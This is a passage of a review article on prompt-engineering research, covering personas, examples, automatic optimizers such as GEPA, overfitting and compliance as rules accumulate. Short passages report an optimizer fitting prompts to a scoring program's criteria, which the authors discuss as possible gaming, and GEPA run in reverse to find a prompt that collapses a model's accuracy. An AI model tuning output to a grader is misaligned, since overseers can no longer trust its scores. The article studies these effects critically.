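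Personas have clearer effects on open-ended work, which exam questions don't measure. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) found that a short expert persona lowered accuracy on MMLU from 71.6% to 68.0%. But expert personas improved the scores a model judge gave for writing and extracting information, and a "safety monitor" persona raised the refusal rate for harmful requests on one test from 53% to 71%. Hu and colleagues suggest that personas strengthen behaviors learned in post-training, such as tone and refusal, but make models worse at recalling facts.

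*How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2026) ran tasks from real conversations with and without the persona the user had assigned. With the persona, a model judge found noticeably more expert depth in the answers of six of eight models, including GPT-5.4. But all eight followed explicit constraints less often, by 17 to 30 points. A program checked these constraints, which included word limits and required keywords, so the judge's preferences can't explain the drop. A cardiologist persona might therefore improve the content of a clinical guideline but make it less likely to follow the format that software needs to read it.

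### Adding information compared with changing the phrasing

Most of this advice changes how a prompt sounds. In *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models*, Krazius, Schlippe and Libbrecht (2026) tested the effect of adding solved examples. They gave GPT-4o mini 200 questions from each of six tests. The model averaged 74.5% with instructions alone, 77.8% with a fixed set of 200 examples, and 78.3% with the five examples most similar to each question, chosen from a pool of 300. With prompts rewritten by an optimizer, it scored about 74%.

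The gain from examples was largest in mathematics, where accuracy rose from 54.5% to 66%. Examples didn't help on BoolQ, where each question comes with a passage containing the answer. The study found no significant difference between the best and second-best methods on any test, but often both methods used examples, so this comparison didn't directly test whether examples beat instructions alone. The study used one older model and a single run, and did not vary tone.

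Çelebi and Penczynski (2026) make a more direct comparison in *Much Ado about Prompting*. They had four models classify messages people wrote in economics experiments, using the codebooks (written rules for classification) given to human annotators. One task was to recognise promises. The other two were to judge how many steps ahead a player was reasoning about other players, in a voting game and in coordination games. The table shows how often GPT 5.4 agreed with the human label.

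| Prompt | Promises | Voting game | Coordination games |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-line descriptions | 73% | 47% | 50% |
| One-line descriptions, high reasoning effort | 83% | 36% | 69% |
| One-line descriptions and worked examples | 90% | 85% | 70% |
| Full codebook | 74% | 81% | 81% |
| Full codebook and worked examples | 88% | 84% | 82% |

In the two strategy tasks, the full codebook added more than 30 points. Definitions added almost nothing for promises, presumably because the model already knew what a promise was, but examples showed what the annotators counted as one. More reasoning did not reliably make up for missing definitions, and in the voting game it made the results worse, perhaps because the model reasoned from a wrong idea of the categories.

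Çelebi and Penczynski then varied the presentation. With one-line descriptions, 12 of 48 formatting changes across the four models had a significant effect, some positive and some negative. With the full codebook, only two of 48 did. Paraphrasing the full codebook changed accuracy by less than a point when the prompt contained no examples, and a persona alone never had a significant effect. A sentence naming the type of experiment raised GPT 5.4's accuracy by about 3 points in some cases, but such a sentence adds information as well as changing the presentation.

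Supplying task information therefore helped far more than changing the tone or framing, when the model lacked that information. The conditions were favourable, because the codebooks were unusually precise and the test excluded every message the two annotators disagreed on. A vaguer codebook may need to be clarified first. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), which covers 14 political science studies, found that clarifying an underspecified codebook reduced disagreement among people and among the more capable models.

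Çelebi and Penczynski suggest that stable answers under rewording are a sign that a prompt contains enough information. But stable answers can still be wrong. Even with the full codebook and examples, GPT 5.4 disagreed with the annotators on 12% to 18% of messages.

Results like these are the best argument for prompt engineering. A developer can correct a large share of a model's errors without training the model, by writing down the rules and adding examples of difficult cases. Despite their null results, Basil and colleagues think it is worth testing several prompts for a specific use. A company that handles one narrow type of request may benefit from a phrase that helps on some questions in a broad exam but hurts equally on others. It would need to test the phrase on held-out examples to confirm this.

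Models don't always use the information in a prompt. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) swapped the category definitions in three political codebooks, so a label such as "rally" might be paired with the definition of another type of protest. On protest reports, Mistral 7B, a small older model, followed the supplied definition 11% of the time and the label's original meaning 56% of the time. Further training on the original labels did not reliably make models follow the definitions more often, but adding examples whose labels matched the new definitions helped substantially. A company that uses "urgent" in an unusual sense may therefore do better to add matching examples or choose a different word than to rely on a definition alone, at least with a small model.

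## Controlled trials of automatic prompt optimization

Developers who write rules and examples by hand have to guess what the model is missing. A prompt optimizer automates this work by running a prompt on examples with known answers, proposing changes and keeping those that raise the score. In most recent optimizers, a language model reads the errors and writes the new instructions. Researchers have reported large gains from this method on some models and tasks, and no gains on others.

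### How GEPA turns errors into instructions

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) introduced the optimizer that most of the later trials use. GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, needs a starting prompt, examples with a way to score them, and a limit on how many times it may run the system. It divides the examples into a feedback set, which it learns from, and a validation set, which it uses only to compare prompts.

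In each round, GEPA picks a prompt from a pool, which at first holds only the starting prompt, and runs it on a few feedback examples. It records the model's reasoning and answers, along with any explanation from the scoring program, such as a compiler's error message. A language model then reads this record, works out what went wrong and rewrites the prompt. GEPA runs the new prompt on the same examples. If the score rises, GEPA adds the new prompt to the pool and scores it on the whole validation set. Otherwise, GEPA discards it. After using up its allotted runs, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average validation score.

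The "Pareto" part of GEPA is its rule for choosing which prompt to revise next. Suppose prompt A solves validation examples 1, 2 and 3, prompt B solves 1 and 2, and prompt C solves only 4. GEPA drops B, because A does at least as well on every example and better on one. It then picks A with probability 3/4 and C with probability 1/4, in proportion to the number of examples on which each is best. An optimizer that always revised the highest-scoring prompt would never build on C, the only prompt that solves example 4. On four tests with Qwen3 8B, GEPA's rule produced an average gain of 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always revising the highest-scoring prompt.

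The resulting instructions are readable. In one system, a model searches twice to answer each question from HotpotQA, a test in which each answer requires facts from two Wikipedia articles. The starting prompt for the second search was "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query." GEPA's version told the model to look for what the first search had missed. For example, if the first search found the population of a parish but the question was about the surrounding region, the model should search for the region.

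Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with three other prompt optimizers (MIPROv2, TextGrad and Trace) and with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that adjusts a model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. MIPROv2 generates instructions and sets of solved examples, and uses a statistical model of earlier scores to choose which combinations to test. In TextGrad, one model criticises an answer and another edits the prompt in response. The table shows average scores over six tests covering search, mathematics, instruction following and privacy.

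| Method | Qwen3 8B | GPT-4.1 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| Starting prompts | 45.2 | 53.0 |
| GRPO | 48.9 | not tested |
| MIPROv2 | 47.8 | 58.7 |
| TextGrad | not tested | 59.1 |
| Trace | not tested | 56.3 |
| GEPA | 54.9 | 65.2 |

GEPA used about 3,900 runs per test on average, and GRPO used 24,000. Reinforcement learning often takes hundreds of thousands of runs, so the comparison is better evidence that GEPA learns quickly than of what training could eventually achieve. GRPO scored higher than GEPA on the AIME mathematics problems (38% against 32%). Almost two thirds of GEPA's total gain on Qwen3 8B came from the two search tests, where the starting prompts contained almost no instructions on how to search.

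### An applied case: errors in medical notes

Myles, Schrempf and Harris-Birtill (2026), in *Importance of Prompt Optimisation for Error Detection in Medical Notes*, used GEPA to optimize prompts for a model that decides whether a clinical note contains a medical error. Annotators had inserted one error into some of the notes. The optimization used notes based on exam questions, with feedback that included the wrong sentence and its correction. The researchers then tested the prompts on 597 new notes of the same kind and on 328 real notes from hospitals in Washington state, a source not used in the optimization.

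| Model | Exam-based notes, before | After | Hospital notes, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 72.0% | 81.6% | 57.6% | 72.9% |
| Qwen3 32B | 60.2% | 70.0% | 53.4% | 67.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 58.5% | 61.5% | 53.7% | 65.9% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 51.1% | 52.1% | 51.8% | 50.0% |

Across both sets, GPT-5's score rose from 66.9% to 78.5% and Qwen3 32B's from 57.8% to 69.0%. Two doctors scored 79.6% and 71.6%. The models' gains are too large to be due to chance, and scores also improved on the hospital notes, so GEPA had not merely fitted the prompts to the quirks of exam questions. The two smallest models gained nothing, perhaps because they could not apply the longer instructions.

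The result is less clear as evidence about medical reasoning. GEPA could have used the feedback to fit the prompt to the kinds of errors annotators insert, which may differ from real mistakes in notes. Changing the model would also have helped with the hospital notes, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 71.9% with the original prompt, almost as high as GPT-5 with the optimized one.

### Which errors an optimizer can correct

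Yang and Li (2026), in *Compile as Hypothesis*, found no significant gain from any of four kinds of optimizer, including GEPA, on Qwen3.8 Flash, a strong reasoning model. On a financial analysis task, the plain prompt averaged about 0.667 out of 1, which left room for improvement, but GEPA raised the score by only 0.002. Another optimizer began from rules based on a profile of the model's supposed weaknesses, and in three runs the score fell to about 0.13 or 0.14.

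In these main runs, the optimizers had only five examples to learn from and eight for validation, and the researchers tested the result on 20 held-out examples. Twenty examples are enough to detect a collapse in performance but not to rule out a gain of a few points. GEPA also had far more data in the trials where it did well.

Yang and Li divide errors into three types: gaps in the model's knowledge, outputs that hit a length limit before reaching an answer, and mistakes in format or protocol, such as using the wrong name for a field. They conclude that prompt optimization can correct only mistakes in format or protocol.

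To test the length limit, they allowed the model only 150 tokens. Its score fell to 0.15, and none of the six approaches raised it. To test missing knowledge, they used Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by experts. The model got two or three of 30 held-out questions right under every approach. GEPA had added rules about chemical notation and physics to the prompt, but these didn't help with new questions. On 190 questions from GPQA Diamond, five approaches scored between 85.3% and 86.8%, and GEPA rejected every rewrite it produced in 28 rounds.

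Yang and Li did not run a separate experiment on format errors with a real model, so their positive claim has less support than their negative ones. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) provides better evidence for the positive claim. Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues ran GEPA on two recent reasoning models and tested the resulting prompts on 250 competition mathematics problems. Scores rose from 85.2% to 90.8% for DeepSeek V4 Flash and from 82.8% to 90.4% for Qwen3.8 27B. A handwritten prompt reached 87.2% and 86.8%, respectively.

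Much of DeepSeek's improvement came from formatting its answers correctly. GEPA's prompt included instructions to output only the final answer, give exact values instead of decimals, and write multiple-choice answers in the form the scoring program expected. Without these instructions, the model had often solved the problem but written the answer in a form that didn't match the expected one. On HotpotQA, with all the necessary articles supplied, the models already gave short answers in the expected form. GEPA didn't improve either model, and the handwritten prompt made both slightly worse.

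GEPA's mathematics prompt also reduced DeepSeek's average output from 1,104 tokens to 727. By shortening answers, a prompt can therefore keep some of them from being cut off, as long as the token limit leaves room for the reasoning the model needs.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Is a Coin Flip*, reached a similar diagnosis from more runs. They applied six optimization methods to four tasks on Claude Haiku, three times each. Of the 72 optimized prompts, 49% scored below the plain prompt, and the failure rate was higher on Amazon's Nova Lite. But on one task all six methods improved the score, by up to 6.8 points. The researchers argue that optimization helps only when the task calls for an output format that the model can produce but does not use by default. They propose a ten-minute test to check for such a format before a developer pays for a full search.

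Agrawal and colleagues also ran GEPA in reverse, searching for a prompt that would make a model fail. The prompt it found kept the original instructions but mixed in trivia about honey, dolphins and the Nile. GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on AIME problems fell from 76% to 10%. Most of the drop was due to format, because the model ended its answers with the placeholder from the format instruction instead of a number.

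Missing knowledge is too broad a category, however, because a prompt can supply some of it. Each question in Humanity's Last Exam requires different facts, so no general instruction can supply them all. A model also lacks a company's date convention, but one sentence can supply it for every file. The codebooks for classifying messages worked this way, and part of GEPA's prompt for medical notes probably did too. An optimizer can find such a rule if the correct answers reveal it and enough examples depend on it.

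Better instructions help little when the model lacks the ability a task requires. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) optimized the harness of GPT-OSS-20B, meaning the prompts and code around the model, and counted how often it solved each task over repeated attempts. On a set of legal tasks, optimization mostly raised the model's success rate on tasks it could already sometimes solve. On another set, the model solved a few tasks it had not solved before, but 68 of 100 remained unsolved in every attempt. The Bayesian account of prompting would predict these results.

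### When the optimizer learns the grading rules

In the one exception to Yang and Li's null results, GEPA substantially improved GPT-6's financial analysis score. They report a gain of 0.14, but the two scores they give, 0.8914 and 0.7039, differ by 0.19. Their appendix lists the optimized prompt's score as 0.8441, which fits a gain of 0.14.

The prompt contained a section of style rules that closely matched the scoring program's criteria, including two templates for the summary and the exact names of the required figures. GEPA had inferred these rules from feedback on failed answers. When Yang and Li deleted the section, the score fell to 0.8092, so about a quarter of the 0.14 gain came from these rules. They attribute the rest to clearer instructions about the order of calculations and the meaning of accounting terms. This split is only approximate because there were 20 held-out examples.

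Yang and Li describe the reconstruction as gaming, but whether it is depends on why the rules exist. The optimizer is supposed to learn the exact names if the company's software requires them, but if only the scoring program requires them, the higher score doesn't help users. A developer can check by reading the optimized prompt and asking whether anyone would want each rule if there were no test.

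The model behind a service can also change during a trial. Yang and Li found that a model gateway had sent some of their GPT-6 requests to a different model during an outage, and they discarded those results. In another case, the same prompt scored 87% on GPQA Diamond and 65% two days later, apparently because the provider had changed something. If an old prompt had been tested on the first day and a new one on the second, the new prompt would have seemed to cause the drop. Yang and Li therefore compare only prompts tested on the same day.

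### Requirements that the optimizer does not score

A real prompt usually contains several requirements, but an optimizer often scores only one. *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?* (Han and Kim, 2026) is a preregistered study, with its hypotheses, measures and statistical tests fixed before the main runs. Han and Kim gave Claude Haiku 4.5 HotpotQA questions and a set of paragraphs. The prompt told the model to reply with only a single JSON object (a text format that software can read), cite the paragraphs it used, keep the answer to 20 words, and say when the paragraphs did not contain the answer. The optimizers GEPA, MIPROv2 and TextGrad could rewrite the whole prompt, but they received only the exact-match score, the share of answers identical to the reference answer.

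By the preregistered measure, the prompts from all three optimizers led to violations of other requirements. For example, many more replies had invalid citations. Han and Kim examined the replies and found that most of these violations occurred because replies were cut off at a 200-token limit. The new prompts led the model to write out its reasoning before the JSON object, so many replies ended before the object appeared, and the scoring rules counted a missing object as a violation of every requirement. Han and Kim then reran the same prompts with a limit of 1,024 tokens.

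| | Initial prompt | GEPA | MIPROv2 | TextGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match, 200-token limit | 19.3% | 53.6% | 40.6% | 51.7% |
| Exact match, 1,024-token limit | 19.3% | 62.2% | 63.9% | 54.9% |
| No answer found, 200-token limit | 0.7% | 27.5% | 47.0% | 13.9% |
| No answer found, 1,024-token limit | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reasoning before the JSON, 1,024-token limit | 2.7% | 38.9% | 62.2% | 25.7% |

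With the larger limit, the apparent damage to citations, answer length and honesty disappeared. Under GEPA's prompts, the model had seemed to recognise only 33% of unanswerable questions, down from 89%, but it recognised 88% when its replies were not cut off. It still broke the instruction to reply only in JSON. Software that searches the reply for a JSON object could handle this, but software that expects only JSON would fail on every such reply.

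The optimizers kept these prompts because reasoning improved more answers than the limit ruined. Their score ignored any text before the object, so adding such text did not lower it. Reading the prompts would not have revealed the problem either, because the key phrase of each requirement remained in the optimized prompt in 61 of 63 cases across the three optimizers and two question-answering tests. Han and Kim searched only for the phrase, so other text may have weakened or contradicted it.

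With the initial prompt, Haiku broke the strict JSON rule in about 90% of replies, usually by putting formatting marks around the object, which a program can easily remove. Its exact-match score was also very low, given that DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 67% on similar questions with a one-line prompt in the trial by Giummarra and colleagues. The models differ, but Haiku may have been giving correct answers in more words than the reference answers used. If so, part of GEPA's 34-point gain was another correction of format.

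One remedy is to include the other requirements in the score. Han and Kim did this by giving zero to any reply that broke one. The share of GEPA's replies that strictly followed the JSON rule rose from 19% to 74%, but exact match fell from 53.6% to 47.4%. TextGrad's exact match fell by 14 points, and its format improved less. MIPROv2 returned the initial prompt. A developer therefore has to decide how much accuracy to give up for a clean format. Letting the model reason first and having a program extract the JSON object may sacrifice less accuracy, if the output limit is high enough.

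### Overfitting to the examples

An optimizer that tries many prompts on the same validation examples tends to choose one that was lucky on them. Giummarra and colleagues estimate the effect with a rough formula. If an optimizer tests k prompts that are no better than the original on n examples, the best of them will appear to improve the score by about

(σ/√n) × √(2 ln k),

where σ is the standard deviation, across examples, of the difference between the new and old scores. In GEPA's HotpotQA run on DeepSeek, nine prompts competed on 100 examples and σ was 0.181. The formula gives 0.0181 × 2.10 ≈ 0.038, or 3.8 points. The real validation gain was 1.3 points, and it vanished on the held-out questions. In the mathematics run, only three prompts competed, so luck would account for about 3.4 points. The validation gain was 6.0 points, and most of it carried over.

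The formula somewhat overstates the effect. A simulation gave a median of 2.6 points for the HotpotQA run and 1.9 for the mathematics run. Giummarra and colleagues also tested a second optimizer, SkillOpt, which edits a separate document of instructions. On HotpotQA with Qwen3.8 27B, it raised the validation score from 62.0 to 77.6 but lowered the held-out score by 3.2 points. The validation gain is too large for luck alone to explain. The plain prompt had scored 82 on the held-out questions, so SkillOpt may have been correcting a problem that the plain prompt did not have.

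Optimized prompts normally gain less on held-out examples than on validation examples. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (Mitra and Mahmud, 2026) reports gains of 7.9 points on validation examples and 5.2 on held-out ones across 17 runs. For MMLU, Mitra and Mahmud optimized a separate prompt for each of six subjects. Across 393 questions, these prompts corrected 31 of GPT-4o mini's wrong answers and made 23 correct answers wrong. If the prompts made no real difference, a gap at least this large would occur about a third of the time. On a test of following precise instructions, however, the new prompt corrected 12 of GPT-4.1 Mini's wrong answers and made only two correct answers wrong, which would happen by chance about 1% of the time. This again suggests that optimizers work best on errors of form.

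The same bias affects live experiments. Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, optimized the prompt of a mental-health chatbot over eight rounds. In each round, they tried new prompts on some users and kept the one that brought the most people back the next day. The measured improvements added up to a 29.4% rise in next-day returns, but correcting for the bias from selecting the best-performing prompts reduced the estimate to 13.2%. Next-day returns are also an indirect measure of whether the chatbot helps users, although the team excluded prompts that did worse on its safety and sycophancy tests.

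As the theory suggests, longer prompts overfit more easily. *TextReg* (2026) describes how optimizers accumulate narrow instructions that fit particular samples, and warns that the resulting prompt can still do well on held-out examples from the same source while failing on harder or slightly different tasks. The hospital notes in the medical study served as a test for this kind of failure. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026), the last two candidates had longer prompts and scored worse on validation, so GEPA kept a shorter one. That prompt raised the score from 0.702 to 0.781 on 500 tasks about topics not used during optimization, a smaller gain than on the 24 validation tasks.

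Length is at most part of the problem, since GEPA's successful mathematics prompt for Qwen also increased the average input, from 163 to 1,414 tokens. Gong and Wen (2026), in *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, analysed about 2,100 successive changes to prompts to find which kinds of edits help or harm. On tasks that require a sequence of steps, edits that added irrelevant or redundant material were associated with results 6 points worse, and edits that asked the model to monitor its own reasoning with results 6 points better. Of 60 associations, only these two remained significant after correction for multiple tests. The optimizers chose the edits, often after a failure, so the edits may not have caused even these two differences.

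### Transfer to other models and tasks

The GEPA trial provides the best evidence that a prompt optimized for one model can help another. Prompts that GEPA had developed for Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 for prompts developed on GPT-4.1 Mini itself. About half of the transferred gain came from HotpotQA, where the prompts explained how to search. Such advice describes the task, so it should help any model that does not already follow it. There was probably less to explain in the chess puzzles and logical inference tasks, where the results were discouraging.

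Transfer between tasks looks weaker. Yang and Li applied a prompt optimized for contracts to mathematics without further changes, and it scored 0.8439, almost the same as the plain mathematics prompt's 0.8436. They report that the transferred prompt worked and beat a new search by a wide margin, but the margin was wide because the new search did badly. Gong and Wen found more generally that prompts which improved one benchmark often failed to improve another, across several optimizers and models.

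### Simple methods that do nearly as well

An elaborate optimizer may be unnecessary if the gains come mainly from proposing several prompts and testing them. *Simplicity Goes Far* (Chen, 2026) tested a method that repeatedly shows a language model a few random examples, asks it to write a prompt and scores that prompt on validation examples. The method keeps the best prompt and never analyses errors. On GPT-4.1 Mini, it matched GEPA's average of 61.1% over six tests with 55% fewer runs. GEPA scored 6 points higher on HotpotQA and also did better on some mathematics, while the simple method did better on instruction following, privacy and fact checking. Chen ran this comparison with a single random seed, so the exact tie is weak evidence that the two methods perform equally well.

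Zhu and colleagues compared three methods that all used the same model to write prompts. The simplest method gave that model the current prompt and a summary of its errors, and asked for variations. The most elaborate used a team of AI agents that wrote and ran code to diagnose the errors. On three benchmarks, the simplest method averaged 80.3% and the agents 80.7%. The agents did best on financial formulas, where one mistake leads to others, but the simplest method did best at classifying terms in financial documents.

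*Error Taxonomy-Guided Prompt Optimization* (Singh, Yadav and Blanco, 2026) describes the method closest to how a careful developer might work. The method runs the original prompt several times, collects all the failures and has a language model sort them into categories. It drops any category that occurs in only one problem, then writes advice for the most common ones and adds it to the prompt in a single step. On GPT-4.1 Mini, it averaged 69.1% over six tests, compared with 67.7% for GEPA, 67.2% for MIPROv2 and 66.1% for a plain request to reason step by step. It used about a third as many tokens as GEPA. The largest gain was 6 points, on a test of formal logic, and the gain on AIME problems was only 2 points. Even when the new prompt helps little, the developer gets a list of the model's recurring errors and how often each one occurs.

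## Tests with many or conflicting instructions

A developer can write a rule against each recurring error and add another whenever a new error turns up. Suppose a prompt has grown to 20 rules this way, the model follows each rule in 99% of its answers, and failures on different rules are independent. The model then follows all 20 rules in 0.99²⁰ ≈ 82% of its answers. With 40 such rules, the figure is 67%. With 20 rules, each followed 95% of the time, it is 36%.

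This arithmetic alone doesn't justify leaving a rule out, because an answer can also fail a requirement that the prompt doesn't mention. Suppose 5% of answers contain an error that none of the 20 rules covers. Then 0.82 × 0.95 ≈ 78% of answers are free of errors. A 21st rule that reduces these additional errors to 1% of answers raises the error-free share to 81%. But the gain disappears if the new rule also lowers the model's compliance with each of the other 20 rules from 99% to 98.8%.

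### How compliance falls as rules accumulate

In *When Instructions Multiply*, Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) tested how well ten models from 2024 and early 2025 followed instructions as the number of instructions grew. They took 216 writing tasks, such as a blog post about a trip to Japan, and added between one and ten compatible rules on matters like keywords, length and capital letters. A program checked whether the answers followed each rule. In one comparison, the answers met all the rules 57% of the time when there were five and 21% of the time when there were ten.

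If the rules were equally hard and the failures independent, these results would mean that the models followed each rule about 89% of the time in a set of five and 86% in a set of ten. At a constant 89%, the models would have followed all ten rules in 33% of answers. So most of the drop from 57% to 21% comes from multiplying more probabilities together, and the rest from weaker compliance with each rule. *Curse of Instructions*, an earlier paper by the same group, found that GPT-4o's success rate on a whole set of rules was close to the product of its rates on the individual rules.

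A model judge would have made the decline look much smaller. GPT-4o, as the judge, accepted 82% of answers when there were five rules and 66% when there were ten.

Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested 15 newer models with up to 12 rules drawn from 36 types. The average share of rules followed fit the formula 72% × 0.922ᵏ⁻¹, where k is the number of rules, and fell to 41% with eight rules. Failures on different rules were almost uncorrelated. The models met all eight rules in 5.7% of answers, far more than the 0.08% (0.41⁸) expected if every rule had an independent 41% chance of being followed, because the averages mix strong models with weak ones and easy rules with hard ones. The share of answers that met every rule fell below half at seven rules for GPT-5.5, the strongest model, and at three or fewer for 12 of the 15 models.

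These rules were hard even one at a time. Some required an exact number of words or banned a letter, and following one rule can make another harder to follow. Part of the decline may therefore have occurred because the writing task itself got harder. Asking the models to plan before writing did not help. Letting them correct their answers, or taking the best of five attempts, postponed the decline by only one or two rules.

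Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, removed this complication by using meaningless text and rules that each replace one word with another, so that no rule makes another harder to follow. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, made 95% of the replacements correctly with about 37 rules. When the text had the highest density of words to replace, it reached that accuracy with only about half as many rules. Adding rules and replacements therefore lowered its accuracy even though the rules did not interfere with each other.

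### Long lists and whole documents

The best-known test of long lists is IFScale, which Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, used on 20 models. Each model had to write a business report containing between 10 and 500 specified words. With 500 words, the best model included 68% of them. The researchers found three patterns of decline:

- **Threshold:** o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both reasoning models, were nearly perfect up to 150 words or more, then declined faster.
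- **Linear:** GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined steadily.
- **Exponential:** Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 4 Scout dropped sharply with short lists and eventually levelled off at about 7% to 15%.

With long lists, models mostly left words out altogether instead of using a variant such as "accountable" for "accountability".

Newer models do far better on this test. Arize, which sells software for monitoring AI systems, repeated it in May 2026 and lengthened the list because current models included all 500 words. According to Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* (2026), GPT-5.5 included 99% of the words on lists of up to 5,000, apart from one dip. Claude Opus 4.7 included about half of 5,000 words, and DeepSeek V4 Pro included just over half of 2,000.

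Arize concludes that prompts can now be extremely detailed, but a report that includes 99% of 5,000 required words still omits 50 of them. Rules that each require a word are also unusually easy to follow, because the model satisfies each one permanently once it writes the word, whereas it can break a word limit or a ban at any point until the answer ends.

Mixed rules give a much less favourable result. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) gave five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, between 10 and 160 rules about length, paragraphs, opening and closing text, and required or forbidden words. With 80 rules, no model produced an answer that followed all of them, whatever the format of the list. The models may still have followed most of the rules. If a model followed each of 80 independent rules 95% of the time, only 1.7% of its answers would follow all 80, and one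 rule that it always broke would reduce that to zero.

Models seem to combine rules more easily when each rule applies to only one part of an answer. In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) asked models to draft documents under two kinds of prompt. One gave an outline and attached each rule, such as "the text should be written in German", to a section. The other had far fewer rules, all of which applied to the whole document. The table shows the average scores of five models, where 1 means meeting every requirement.

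| Model | Rules attached to sections | Rules for the whole document |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.59 | 0.71 |

Goldstein and colleagues also kept the number of rules for one section constant while adding rules elsewhere in the document. Each increase in the number of rules lowered the section's score by 0.4% for Kimi K3, 1.5% for GPT-5.5 and 5.5% for GPT-5 nano. For a leading model, then, adding rules about one section only slightly lowers the scores of the others. The whole-document scores are harder to interpret. GPT-5 nano, a small model, tied with GPT-5.5 on them, so they may depend on more than keeping track of rules. The model judge that scored some of the rules also agreed only moderately with people.

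### The position of an instruction

A rule's position in a short list hardly matters. Vasileva shuffled the order of up to 12 rules and found almost no relation between a rule's position and whether the model followed it. In IFScale, models were more likely to miss words in the last third of the list than in the first third, but mainly when the list contained about 150 to 200 words. With more than 300, they missed words more evenly across the list. Moving an important rule to the top may therefore help in a moderately overloaded prompt, but less in a severely overloaded one.

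McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, tested position in a more practical setting, the file of standing instructions that Claude Code reads at the start of each session. Claude Code is a coding agent, a system in which a model edits files and runs commands. McMillan added a rule to begin every new or changed function with the comment "// @tracked", and checked about 16,000 functions from 1,650 sessions. Neither the rule's position nor the length of the file, which ranged from 25 to 500 lines, had a detectable effect on compliance. The experiment could reliably detect a difference of 15 percentage points, but had only a 70% chance of detecting a 10-point effect of length.

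This result is compatible with the steep declines in other tests, because McMillan checked only one rule and the rest of the file was mostly padding. A long prompt with few rules relevant to the task is different from one in which 80 rules apply at once.

Compliance did fall as a session went on. Each additional function reduced the odds that Claude Code would add the comment by about 5.6%. If it complied 90% of the time on the first function, a steady decline at that rate would bring compliance to 79% by the 16th. The actual decline was uneven. McMillan noticed the decline only while analysing the data, so it needs a separate test.

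Other experiments also suggest that distance from the instruction matters more than its place in a list. *We Are What We Repeatedly Do* (Robinette, Hard and colleagues, 2026) reports that long contexts make it harder for models to keep to system instructions. Kutomanov's review describes MMMT-IF, a 2024 test in which users added requirements over a conversation of up to 20 turns. The share of requirements that three models met fell from 81% at the first turn to 64% at the twentieth. Repeating all the requirements at the end of the input raised the share by 22 points on average, which means that much of the models' difficulty was in finding the requirements in the earlier text.

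Putting the rules in the system prompt instead of the user's message does not reliably help. With 160 rules, Eliav found that the system prompt worked better for two models, the user's message worked better for two others, and the placement made no difference for a fifth.

### Prohibitions

When developers see an error, they often add an instruction forbidding it. *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback* (2024) describes how this might backfire, since naming a topic can make a model more likely to mention it, even in an instruction to avoid it. The title refers to how hard it is for people not to think of a pink elephant when told not to.

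Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, tested this on Qwen2.5 7B, a small model from 2024. Each of 2,500 prompts had one natural answer, such as "Paris" for the capital of France. Rana measured the probability P₀ that the model would give that word without a ban, then added an instruction not to use it. The chance that the model used the word anyway was roughly

1 / (1 + e^(2.95 − 2.76P₀)),

which is 5% when P₀ is near zero, 17% when it is 0.5 and 45% when it is 1. The ban therefore failed most often where the developer would need it most.

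Banning a word raised its probability in 27% of the prompts where the ban failed and in 13% of those where it worked. In most failures, the ban lowered the probability, but not by enough. In Rana's results, weighted by the number of prompts, the ban reduced the word's probability by about 56 percentage points on average when it was originally at least 0.8, but slightly raised it when it was below 0.2. So a ban can be worthwhile against something a model often does, but a list of bans on things it rarely does may achieve nothing. Rana tested only one small model on one-word answers, often with no good alternative to the forbidden word.

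Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, report that most of nine open models showed a rebound after "do not mention X", meaning that X was more probable soon after the instruction than after a long stretch of other text. This comparison, their main measure, can't show that the ban caused the rebound, because any recent mention of a word could make it more likely, even in a sentence that doesn't forbid it. GPT-OSS-20B, one of the newer models, showed little or no rebound.

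A rule can also be negative without naming an unwanted thing. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave models the same word-count rule in several wordings. The table shows how often 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, wrote exactly N words.

| Wording | Correct length |
|---|---|
| "Answer using exactly N words." | 49.5% |
| "Do not fail to answer using exactly N words." | 50.1% |
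| "Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words." | 46.9% |
| "Do not use more or fewer than N words." | 39.0% |
| "Avoid using any number of words other than N." | 28.9% |

The double negative did as well as the plain instruction, so negation can't be the whole explanation. In a second comparison with nine models, a positive sentence that put the number at the end scored 36.7%, against 54.9% for the plain instruction and 33.8% for the worst wording in the table. A short sentence that states the wanted result early seems better than a ban, though the best wording varied between models.

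### When instructions conflict

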